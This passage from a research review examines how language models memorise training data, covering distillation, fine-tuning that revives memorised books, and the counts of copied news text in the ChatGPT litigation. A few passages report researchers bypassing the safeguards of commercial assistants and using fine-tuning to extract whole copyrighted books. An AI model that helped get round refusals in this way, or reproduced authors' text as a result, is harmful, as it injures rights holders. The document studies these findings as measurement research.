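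The risk of memorisation depends on when a document appears in training as well as how often. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B the same codes eight times each, either early or late in training. With a constant learning rate, the typical code ranked about 780th out of 10,000 when all its appearances were in the first fifth of training, and first when they were in the last fifth. The order reversed when the learning rate fell during training, as it does for many developers' models. The typical code then ranked about 23rd when it appeared early and about 4,000th when it appeared late.

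How well a model memorises a document also depends on the other documents in the dataset. When all the planted codes appeared four times, the model had difficulty recalling them, but when the data also contained codes repeated more often, the typical code that appeared four times ranked first. A developer who tests a few documents in a small trial could therefore underestimate how well the model will memorise them in the full dataset.

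A model can also retain more from a document than its exact words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish exact recall from factual memorisation, where the model can answer questions about the content, and stylistic memorisation, where it picks up the form. Their models often learned facts without being able to recite the text. They learned facts least well from bare lists and better from documents that presented the same events in several styles. A developer who turns one page into several differently worded answers might therefore reduce recitation while teaching the model the page's facts more thoroughly. This would be useful if the page gave advice on bread, but unwelcome if it described a neighbour's illness.

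### When a near match is a copy

All these tests look for the original words, so they miss copies in which the model has changed a few details. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for such copies in OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. They had the model generate a million texts without giving it a topic, then searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each text. They measured closeness in meaning with an embedding model and counted a match as memorised if it scored 0.95 or more.

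The model seemed to have memorised almost nothing by the usual test, which measures character-by-character similarity with a threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such string matching undercounts the training data a model reveals by a factor of at least ten.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The generated version has the same question and correct answer as the training example, and almost the same working, but different wrong options. String matching gives the two a similarity of only 0.70, while the embedding score is 0.986. The working in both versions has lost its superscripts, so 12³ × 6⁴ appears as "(12)3 x 64". Someone writing the question afresh would be unlikely to make the same slip, so the generated version is by any ordinary standard a copy that string matching misses.

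A high score does not always mean copying. Embeddings compare meaning, and any two competent explanations of why bread goes stale will mention starch. Scores were also high when Barbero and colleagues used a more generic starting point, which was less likely to lead the model towards its fine-tuning data. The closest matches still averaged 0.857. They chose the threshold of 0.95 by hand, after reading examples at different scores.

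Their choice suits their purpose of finding out whether a competitor could obtain a developer's valuable training data, because two versions of a mathematics problem are about equally useful for training, whatever their wording. But an author has different interests. If an assistant advises someone to slice and freeze a loaf, its answer may be close in meaning to the baker's post and to a hundred other pages, and the score cannot show which of them it came from.

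A near match should therefore be treated as a reason to look more closely. Shared mistakes, odd examples and arbitrary numbers are good evidence of copying because they are hard to explain otherwise. A control model gives a more systematic check. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) counted an example as memorised only if the trained model came close to reproducing it and a model that had not trained on it did not.

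Exact matches need a similar check. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Ken Liu and colleagues in which models completed, word for word, texts that had never appeared verbatim in their training data. Much of the text that models complete most readily is standard wording, such as licence notices, that exists in many slightly different versions.

### Whether model-written answers avoid the problem

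Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. A developer might use it to protect authors, but the student may still learn some of the teacher's training data from those answers.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 12B on a million web documents and used it as the teacher for student copies of Pythia 1.4B. They trained one student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. They trained another on text the teacher generated from the first 50 tokens of each document. This second method is closer to what developers do when they collect another model's replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned a third copy of Pythia 1.4B directly on the documents.

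The directly trained copy memorised 0.17% of the documents, and each student memorised 0.07%. Matching the teacher's probabilities probably reduces memorisation because the student isn't trained to predict only the exact next word. If the teacher gives "Wash" a probability of 0.6 and "Rinse" 0.2, the student learns both figures, even when the original document says "Rinse". The student trained on text written by the teacher probably memorised less because the teacher could reproduce only 0.33% of the documents, so most of its continuations must have differed from the originals.

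Some memorised text passed from teacher to student. The teacher had memorised 1,955 documents that the directly trained copy had not. The student that matched probabilities could recite 18 of them, and the student that trained on the teacher's writing could recite 50. Both counts are small for a million documents, but the teacher always began from a document's real opening, so they do not measure how often a teacher would pass on memorised text when answering ordinary questions.

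The benefit also depends on how the developer distils the model. Borkar and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 1.5B student to match a larger model's probabilities on code, and it memorised 3.70% of the sequences, almost the same as the 3.72% from direct fine-tuning. They used the teacher's probabilities unchanged, while Borkar, Chadha and colleagues had flattened them with a higher "temperature" setting, which reduced memorisation in the latter group's tests. The two experiments also used different text, models and numbers of training passes, so the temperature setting may not explain the whole difference.

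Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 examples they obtained from a trained model. On most benchmarks it performed about as well as a copy trained on the original data, but it was clearly worse at following instructions. They argue that distillation can amount to training indirectly on the teacher model's training data.

A model can also memorise generated answers. The ChatGPT conversations had one of the highest memorisation rates in Borkar and colleagues' tests, although they include users' messages as well as replies. But a small Pythia model memorised 0.0091% of Nemotron-CC-v2, a collection of synthetic text, compared with 0.17% of ordinary web text. Repetition and stock phrasing seem to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

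Training an assistant on model-written answers makes it less likely to recite any particular author's page, at least when the model that wrote the answers did not recite that page itself.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

When developers use existing text in preference training instead, the risk of memorisation depends heavily on the method. Pappu and colleagues tested this with several thousand short computer programs that Google's Gemini Ultra had written for the study. A small Gemini model fine-tuned directly on the programs memorised 17.6% of those in the main test.

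They then used the same programs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and trained the small Gemini model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. The Gemini model memorised only 0.9% of the programs. The reward model gives it only one number for each answer, which carries little information about the wording of any example.

Direct preference methods train on the answers themselves. Two Gemma models trained with one such method, IPO, memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs. These figures are close to the rate for ordinary fine-tuning, though they are not strictly comparable because the other tests used a different model. A developer who wants an assistant to learn from human-written answers without reciting them would do better to train a reward model on those answers.

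Later training does not reliably remove what a model memorised during fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning on other data, a model studied by Pappu and colleagues could still reproduce 43–47% of the 319 programs it had memorised during fine-tuning. A test for memorised answers is therefore most useful on the finished assistant, because testing only after fine-tuning may overestimate how much survives.

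Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorise the questions it practises on, though this seems rare. In Pappu and colleagues' main experiment, the model had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts after 70 passes. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, sometimes reproduced its training questions word for word. For some questions, the probability of this rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still only one attempt in 100,000.

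There is little other research on this stage, as the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can fix content in a model even when nobody supplied that content as an answer. Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements that six models had made while reasoning towards correct answers. Training rewarded each whole response, including the errors. In later multiple-choice tests, the models chose those false statements an average of 4.83 percentage points more often than before, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that had received no reward. It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the statement while reasoning. These were the models' own errors, not text from a source, but if a model recites an author's passage in a rewarded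 response, the training could strengthen its memory of that passage in the same way.

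## Testing whether training on human prose brings back older memorised text

Even if tests find that a model doesn't recite its new training answers, it could still recite a book it learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah, Ginsburg and Chakrabarty tested whether fine-tuning on other books makes this more likely. Their training pairs resemble those of instruction backtranslation, so the results are directly relevant to assistants trained on existing human writing.

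### Training on one novelist and testing on others

Liu and colleagues cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half as many words. The instruction in each training pair contained the summary, the author's name and a word count, and the answer was the original excerpt. Pham and colleagues' method produces similar pairs.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three were finished assistants that refused to write out long passages of copyrighted books on request. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of excerpts from 81 books left out of the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 answers for each excerpt.

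For 30 of these books, the models had trained on between 329 and 5,736 pairs from the same author's other work. For the other 51, by 32 authors, the models had trained only on books by the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami. These cross-author tests are more informative, because a model could not have learned the wording of *Twilight* from Murakami's prose.

### What the coverage score counts

The main measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in runs of at least five. If *S*(*a*) is the set of word positions in the book that answer *a* matches in such runs, and the book has |*B*| words, then

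$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_a S(a)\right|}{|B|}$$

Suppose one answer matches words 1 to 8 of a 400-word passage, another matches words 6 to 14, and a third matches words 200 to 205. Together they cover 20 different words, so coverage is 5%. The first two matches merge into a 14-word block, but no single answer contained more than nine of those words in a row, so the researchers also report the longest run in any one answer. They discard matches that also appear in the summary, since the model could have copied those from its instructions.

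The union covers 100 answers for every excerpt, so the model writes roughly a hundred times the length of the book, and a phrase counts if it appears once. The score therefore measures what the model can reproduce over many attempts. A score of 50% does not mean that half of any answer was copied, and an ordinary user would see much less copied text.

The five-word threshold is also low enough to count common phrases like "for the first time in". To see how often such phrases match by chance, Liu and colleagues compared 30 of the books with unrelated books and found that, on average, one book covered only 0.90% of another. Answers that the fine-tuned models wrote about one book covered 11.10% of an unrelated one.

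Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.36% on the 81 test books, with no run longer than 26 words. This is lower than the 11.10% chance figure, presumably because the fine-tuned models write more like novelists and so share more phrases with novels. The chance figure is therefore the fairer baseline. The researchers report that fine-tuning multiplied a book's coverage by as much as 15.3, but part of that increase comes from the change in style.

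Even 11.10% may be too low, because a model retelling a book's plot has more chances to match the book's phrases than a model telling a different story. A better control would be a novel published after the models' training data ended, which they could not have memorised, but all 81 test books came out earlier. Cooper and colleagues tested their method on such novels, and they warn that overlap is hard to interpret as memorisation without such controls.

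### From stock phrases to most of a book

After training on Murakami, the three models covered, on average, 48.5% of the text of the 51 books by other authors. Of the covered words, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of more than 50. Very roughly, short runs covered 37% of an average book and long runs less than 3%. The short runs exceed the chance figure, but some of them must come from the plot and the genre, so the long runs are much stronger evidence of memorisation.

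The books differ enormously in this respect. The table gives results for GPT-4o, with coverage before and after training on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run in one answer | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
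| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

In *Coraline*, Neil Gaiman's children's novel, matching runs of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of the book. The model could hardly have produced these without having memorised the text. *The Love Hypothesis*, a romance by Ali Hazelwood, has a coverage score of 43%, but no answer matched more than 17 words in a row, and the other two models gave similar results. The score may therefore show little more than that a model can write a conventional romance from a detailed summary.

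Coverage was higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads. The cross-author books include many best-sellers, which may explain why coverage was higher in those tests than when the models trained on the same author, where it averaged 35.2%.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the summaries, which kept the characters' names and the order of events, had given away the text. If so, the models should have copied longer runs where the summary overlapped more with the excerpt. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the length of the copied runs had almost no correlation with any of four measures of overlap.

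The models also often recited passages from parts of the book other than the one summarised. This was true of about 40% of GPT-4o's recited runs of more than 20 words and 14% of DeepSeek's. These passages tended to resemble the summary in meaning. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write new scenes in a novelist's style might therefore get existing ones without realising it.

The researchers also asked whether the models had learned the text from whole books or from quotations online. They searched for each book's 50 longest recited passages in two collections of web text used to train other models. On average, 61% of a book's passages had no exact match in either collection. When the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation, this fell to 26%. For passages of more than 150 words, it fell from about 90% to 13%. Most of the text was therefore on the web in some form. The case that the models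 trained on complete copies depends on the passages that still had no match, and on the presence of 80 of the 81 books in one of two well-known pirated collections.

### Woolf's novels and synthetic stories

To see whether other training text had the same effect, Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, and then with 5,736 short stories generated by a GPT model, the same number as the Murakami pairs. They tested the resulting models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

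After training on Murakami, GPT-4o covered 72% of Atwood's book, Gemini 71% and DeepSeek 51%. Training on Woolf gave similar results for all three models. Training on the synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. The abstract of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes this as "near-zero extraction".

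A model trained on Woolf, whose text is free of copyright, reproduced text from a book by Atwood that is in copyright and was not in the fine-tuning data. A developer therefore can't prevent the effect by using only text that is free of copyright. The effect isn't specific to Murakami either, because when the researchers tried five other pairings of a training author with a test author, coverage stayed within about 3% of the Murakami results on average.

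Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, in which the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels but not the synthetic stories. Recalling a memorised passage is an effective way to reduce the loss, so training on many such passages may strengthen the tendency to recall. With a new story, the model has nothing to recall and has to learn to compose the text from the summary. Schwarzschild and colleagues observed something similar with customer codes, which their models copied from the query when possible and memorised otherwise.

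However, the stories differ from Woolf's novels in other ways:

- **Style.** Training on a novelist may move the model from an assistant's manner towards literary prose. Atwood's sentences are more probable in that manner, whether or not the model had seen the training novels before. Plain generated stories would not produce the same shift.
- **Simplicity.** The stories come from a collection called SimpleStories. A model probably predicts simple text well from the start, so the loss is low and training changes the parameters less, even with the same number of pairs.
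- **The author's name.** The instructions for the synthetic stories named an invented author. A model trained on them had no real name to associate with remembered prose, while a model trained on Woolf did.

Two more training sets would help separate these explanations. One is human literary prose that the models have never seen, such as unpublished novels. If pretraining overlap is the cause, training on this prose should bring back little of Atwood's text, but if style is the cause, it should bring back about as much as training on Woolf does. The other is model-written fiction as elaborate as Woolf's. Liu and colleagues compared human prose that was almost certainly in the pretraining data with generated prose that was not, so their datasets differed in both authorship and pretraining overlap.

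They also did not compare rewritten human passages or answers taken from web pages, which matter most to a developer using found text. If the overlap explanation is right, rewriting a passage might weaken the effect because it removes much of the exact wording. Raw web answers were quite possibly in the pretraining data, which would make them more like Woolf's writing. A comparison of novels with synthetic stories cannot confirm either prediction, especially with only one test book.

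### Whether replayed data supports the explanation

Liu and colleagues cite Kotha and Liang (2026), *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, as evidence that such data reactivates knowledge from pretraining. Kotha and Liang trained small models of 150 million parameters on general web text and then on a little data for a particular task, such as mathematics or following instructions. In some runs they mixed more web text into the second stage. Developers usually do this to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but here it also made the model better at the new task.

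The gain was equivalent to having up to 1.87 times as much task data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mixing in general instruction data improved web-navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%, and mixing in general text improved accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%.

These results are only distantly related to reciting Atwood. Kotha and Liang measured how well the models learned the new task, not how much old text they could reproduce. In the small-model experiments, the web text they mixed in was a fresh sample of the same kind of data, not documents the model had already seen. They suggest that the mixture steadies the first steps of fine-tuning and prevents the model from fitting a small dataset too closely. Neither explanation requires the model to recover stored text. The study shows that familiar kinds of data can affect fine-tuning in unexpected ways, but it does not help decide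 between overlap and style.

### Hidden text and erased text

Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary assistant training erases memorised books, in which case later fine-tuning could not bring them back. They used Llama 3.1 405B because Meta has released both the base model and the instruction-tuned assistant made from it.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the tested books |
|---|---|
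| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned assistant | 10.5–24.5% |
| Assistant fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model's longest match was 2,680 words. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to just above chance for some books, and training on Murakami then restored most of it. The same happened with two French novels, even though the fine-tuning text was entirely in English.

Murakami's books do not contain the recovered text, so the model must have stored it in its parameters before fine-tuning. Instruction tuning had made the model much less likely to produce the text but had not removed it. This conclusion is more certain than the explanation for the Woolf comparison because it assumes only that the text had a source. It holds whether fine-tuning worked by encouraging recall or by changing the style.

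Instruction tuning may still have erased some memorised text. Coverage after fine-tuning remained below the base model's best score, either because the model had lost the missing text or because this particular training did not bring it out. The comparison also covered only one model, so other assistant training may have a different effect.

Low scores on a finished assistant can therefore be misleading. *Alpaca against Vicuna*, by Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, similarly found that the usual test, in which a model continues a passage, made instruction-tuned versions of earlier models appear to have memorised less than they had.

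### Books that come out without fine-tuning

Other researchers have tested models without any extra training and shown that they store whole books. Cooper and colleagues examined 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tested base models and counted only 50-token passages that a model would reproduce word for word at least once in 1,000 attempts, a far stricter standard than five matching words.

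By this measure, most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the opening chapter, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, although it could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained both books. An average over many books can therefore hide a few that a model has memorised completely.

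The differences between models are just as large. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, the figure was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B but only 3.9% and 5.8% for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, showed memorisation of only a few well-known quotations from one such book, probably learned elsewhere. The choice of pretraining data can therefore prevent much of the problem.

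Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, turned to commercial assistants, which have safeguards that base models lack. They tested four between August and September 2025, and measured how much of each book came out in long, nearly exact passages. For the same *Harry Potter* book, their best results were:

| Assistant | Share of the book recovered |
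|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each assistant and did not try to recover as much as possible, so the table is not a ranking of how much each model has memorised. *Harry Potter* was also unusual, because the researchers tried eleven books in copyright and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

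These studies used two other methods and also found whole books in models, which makes it more credible that Liu and colleagues recovered stored text. They also show that fine-tuning is only one way to extract it. GPT-4.1 may have memorised much more of *Harry Potter* than its 4% score suggests, because before fine-tuning, the related model GPT-4o scored just as low on many books that it later reproduced at length. None of the models in these studies is newer than 2025, and later ones may differ in what they have memorised and how easily it can be extracted.

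### From novels to web answers

The effect could be weaker in an assistant trained on forum posts and web pages than in these fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues trained finished assistants on a single task, turning summaries into a novelist's prose. A developer building an assistant mixes many tasks and usually follows fine-tuning with preference training, which might suppress any memorised text that fine-tuning had brought out. The study's test prompts also closely matched the training task, whereas a question about why bread goes stale is much less likely to lead an assistant to recite a novel.

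The writers at risk would also be different from those whose writing the developer used. Ines Calder, the baker in the earlier example, posted her advice once on a forum. If few other pages copied it, the model probably memorised little of it during pretraining. Gaiman's and Atwood's books are famous, and a model could reproduce them after training on Calder's post and thousands like it, even though neither novelist's work is in the fine-tuning data. Asking people for permission to use their posts would not protect the novelists.

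A developer can check for this effect by measuring how much the assistant reproduces of well-known works that are not in the fine-tuning data, both before and after fine-tuning. The test should count copied runs of at least 50 words as well as total coverage, and include a recent book that the model cannot have seen. Repeating the test on copies of the model trained on generated answers and on newly written human answers would show whether text found on the web is responsible. If the web answers and the new human answers both bring back old passages, the style of the writing is the more likely cause. If only the web answers do, overlap with the pretraining data is the better explanation, and rewriting those answers or commissioning new ones might prevent the problem.

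## Measuring copied text in everyday answers

Most people who use an assistant want something like a letter, an explanation or a recipe, and are not trying to extract memorised text. To measure how much existing text these users receive, researchers have to make ordinary requests and search the answers for matches. Aerni and colleagues did this in 2024 with that year's models. OpenAI has since reported a far lower figure than theirs, based on ChatGPT's records, in its defence against a copyright suit by the *New York Times* and other publishers.

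### Ordinary requests and a very large search

Aerni and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 prompts covering 15 tasks. The tasks called for creative writing, such as satire and fictional letters; explanation, such as tutorials and encyclopedia articles; or argument, such as film reviews and recommendation letters. The team wrote some of the prompts and took others from Reddit forums where people ask for stories or simple explanations.

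The developers had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. The search missed anything the models had copied from newer pages or private sources.

To discount text that the user had supplied, such as a quotation to write about, the team shortened each match by the length of the longest piece it shared with the prompt. They then gave every character *i* in the answer a number *r*ᵢ, the length of the longest match covering it after this discount. For an answer of *n* characters,

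$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i \ge 50]$$

A 1,000-character answer with two separate matches, one of 60 characters and one of 90, has an overlap rate of 15%. If 20 characters of the shorter match also appear in the prompt, the remaining 40 are too short to count, and the rate falls to 9%.

Average overlap ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. It also varied by task. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%, while half of the stories written for Reddit prompts had no overlap.

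Fifty characters is only eight or nine words. One model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Another wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on a handful of web pages. To separate memorisation from common phrasing, the team asked for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memorisation therefore contributes to the overlap, but a good part of the overlap in news writing probably comes from phrases journalists use all the time.

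Long matches are better evidence of copying, and they were much rarer. Of the roughly 50,000 answers the study collected, about 2.5% contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01%, or about five answers, contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest matches the researchers examined contained code.

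The researchers had chosen these prompts themselves, so they also searched 72,839 answers from two public collections of real conversations with older models. The overlap rates were similar.

### People doing the same tasks

An overlap rate of 10% is hard to judge without knowing how much people's own writing repeats existing text. For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations that people had posted on Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. All dated from 2024, after the models' training data ended.

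Most people reuse almost no existing text, while the models more often reuse a little. The median overlap rate for people was zero on all three tasks, while the models' medians reached 7.5%. People's average was also lower for stories and explanations, but for film reviews it was over 7% because a few reviewers had plagiarised nearly their whole review. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied other websites.

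### Measurements on newer models

No survey of the same breadth seems to have been published for the commercial assistants of 2026. The closest recent study, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), tested three open models, including OLMo 3 32B. The training data of all three is public, so the researchers could search all of it instead of a stand-in for it.

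Researchers asked each model to continue everyday sentences written by volunteers, after removing any sentence that appeared in the training data. Between 0.4% and 0.9% of the continuations contained a match of at least 50 tokens with the training data. When the researchers instead prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of a training document, as an extraction test does, the share was 9.0–13.6%.

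An extraction test does not always give the upper limit on copying, though. With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained a match that long, mostly from coding exercises and other code. These were base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to assistants.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a much narrower check that covers some of OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Sol. Researchers gave GPT models the title and abstract of a real research paper and had them write a full one. They searched the result for runs of 8 and 13 words from the body of the real paper, ignoring runs that also appeared in the abstract, and used a different paper as a control to see how many matches occur by chance. They concluded that the models had not reproduced the 2019 conference papers they had probably seen in training. But they compared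 each generated paper only with its source and the control, so they would have missed text copied from anywhere else.

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI had to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the brief OpenAI filed on 23 October 2026 (docket entry 2207). According to the summary, OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the sample, or 1.2 per million conversations. OpenAI cites the figure to support its fair use defence.

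OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, gives the same count and lists rates that it attributes to the publishers' own experts. Converted to copies per million conversations, they are:

| Text searched for | Copies per million conversations |
|---|---|
| *The New York Times* and the Daily News group | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
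| *The Intercept* | 0.02 |

At the last rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half a copy, so that expert must have searched a larger set. The rates are therefore not strictly comparable, but all are very low.

The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise rate. If the conversations were selected at random, a count of 24 would put the true rate between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million, with 95% confidence. The publishers' main objection is that the conversations were not selected fairly.

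OpenAI's expert also ran a test with chosen prompts, asking about 710 randomly selected articles, and found no verbatim copying in over 68,000 answers. This is weaker evidence than the result of 24 in 20 million. Even if every answer were an independent trial, zero in 68,000 would be compatible with a rate as high as 44 per million.

### The dispute over the logs

In July 2026 the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample. They had originally requested 120 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI:

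- deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and went on deleting after a judge ordered it to stop in May 2025;
- replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample, which left too few in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer the question;
- first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, some of which remain and hide the publishers' names and web addresses.

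OpenAI rejects this account and says the publishers want to avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI had earlier argued that handing over whole conversations would invade its users' privacy, and offered to search for the relevant ones itself. Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to hand over the full sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

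The replaced conversations alone could not hide a high rate. If the original two million had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the rate for the whole sample would have been about 2.3 per million instead of 1.2. The effect of the deletions is harder to assess, because nobody can compare the missing conversations with the surviving ones, and people who delete their chats may use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them. Redactions could also lower the count, since a single hidden word breaks a verbatim match in two.

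Another set of logs allows a partial check. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* says that both sides' first expert reports identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations. That total is presumably the 20 million sample plus the 88 million older logs.

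Even if all 68 came from the older logs, the rate there would be only about 0.8 per million, so the filter is probably not the main reason for the low figure. However, the publishers were still planning another expert report when they filed their July motion, and they say the older logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages.

According to PPC Land, when both sides asked for judgment in September, the publishers held back their claims about OpenAI's outputs until the court decided on the sanctions. The court had not ruled on the requests for judgment by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

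### Why the two results are so far apart

| | Aerni and colleagues | OpenAI's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Text searched for | 10 terabytes of web pages | The suing publishers' articles |
| Requests | Prompts for 15 writing tasks | Real ChatGPT conversations |
| What counts | Answers with a match of a given length | Instances of verbatim copying |
| Rate per million | 25,000 answers (100 characters or more); 100 answers (1,000 or more) | 1.2 copies per million conversations |

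Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of text to search for. The publishers are suing over about 10.8 million articles, which at 5,000 characters each would amount to 54 gigabytes, or about half of one per cent of the web collection that Aerni and colleagues searched. OpenAI's expert would not have counted a Wikipedia article, a block of code or a baker's forum post that ChatGPT reproduced, even though code and encyclopedia text are among the material that models reproduce at greatest length.

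The requests differ just as much. Every prompt in the 2024 study asked for a piece of writing, often a kind with thousands of versions online. ChatGPT users also ask for help with spreadsheets, translations and personal problems, and few of these conversations could lead ChatGPT to copy a news article. If only one conversation in a thousand touched on a subject covered in the publishers' articles, 1.2 copies per million conversations would mean 1,200 per million relevant ones. The true share of relevant conversations is unknown. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers' expert had expected 10 to 60 conversations per million to contain "relevant information", but that category may include much more than verbatim copying.

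The two teams also counted different things. Aerni and colleagues' headline figure of 7–15% is a share of characters, so it cannot be compared with a count of conversations. The shares of answers with long matches are more comparable, but one conversation may contain many answers. OpenAI's memorandum gives no minimum length alongside its count, but it reports that the longest copies in the logs were 29 and 43 words, or very roughly 175 and 260 characters. The experts therefore found no copies of news articles that meet the 1,000-character standard.

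Safeguards and refusals may widen the gap a little. Aerni and colleagues left out refusals, while the ChatGPT logs presumably include them. Some safeguards were also active in the 2024 study, where Gemini sometimes returned an error instead of a recited passage.

If the sample is sound, the *Times* can use OpenAI's figure to estimate how often ChatGPT users received its articles word for word. Ines Calder, the baker in the earlier example, can learn nothing about her post from that figure, because nobody searched for the post. Users can learn from Aerni and colleagues' figures how likely an answer is to contain existing text, but not how often any one author's work appears.

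Neither result shows whether training on found answers increases copying. The developers of the models in the 2024 study did not disclose their training data. OpenAI's figure concerns articles that the publishers say the company used in pretraining, and OpenAI denies having fine-tuned GPT-3 on a licensed archive of the *Times*.

### A test for an assistant trained on found text

A developer who has trained an assistant on found answers can measure their effect by comparing the assistant with a model that differs only in where its training answers came from, as in the direct test described earlier. Both models must go through the same later stages, or the developer could mistake the effect of another stage for the effect of found text. *ParaPO* (2025), a study of how to reduce copying, measured overlap in creative writing by counting matching 11-grams, or runs of 11 words. The open model Tülu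 3 8B scored 16.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.7 in its final version.

Both models should then answer two sets of prompts. One set should ask questions that the training documents answer, without quoting them. For Calder's post, such a prompt might be "How can I stop a loaf going hard?" The other set should contain everyday requests on unrelated subjects. Barmina and colleagues found long matches in 1.4–2.8% of outputs when their prompts resembled the training data, compared with 0.4–0.9% for general sentences. A test with only general prompts could therefore miss most of the copying. The developer should remove any prompt that appears word for word in the training data, and use the same standing instructions and filters that the finished assistant will have. Repeating the test without the filters would show how much they affect the result.

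Developers should run at least two searches for copied text in the answers. The first should cover the original documents behind the training answers, including the parts that rewriting or excerpting removed. This takes little compute because the collection is small. The second should cover the pretraining data or a large web collection, to catch older text that the training may have led the model to reproduce again. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time just to index OLMo 3's pretraining data, so many developers will have to search a smaller collection.

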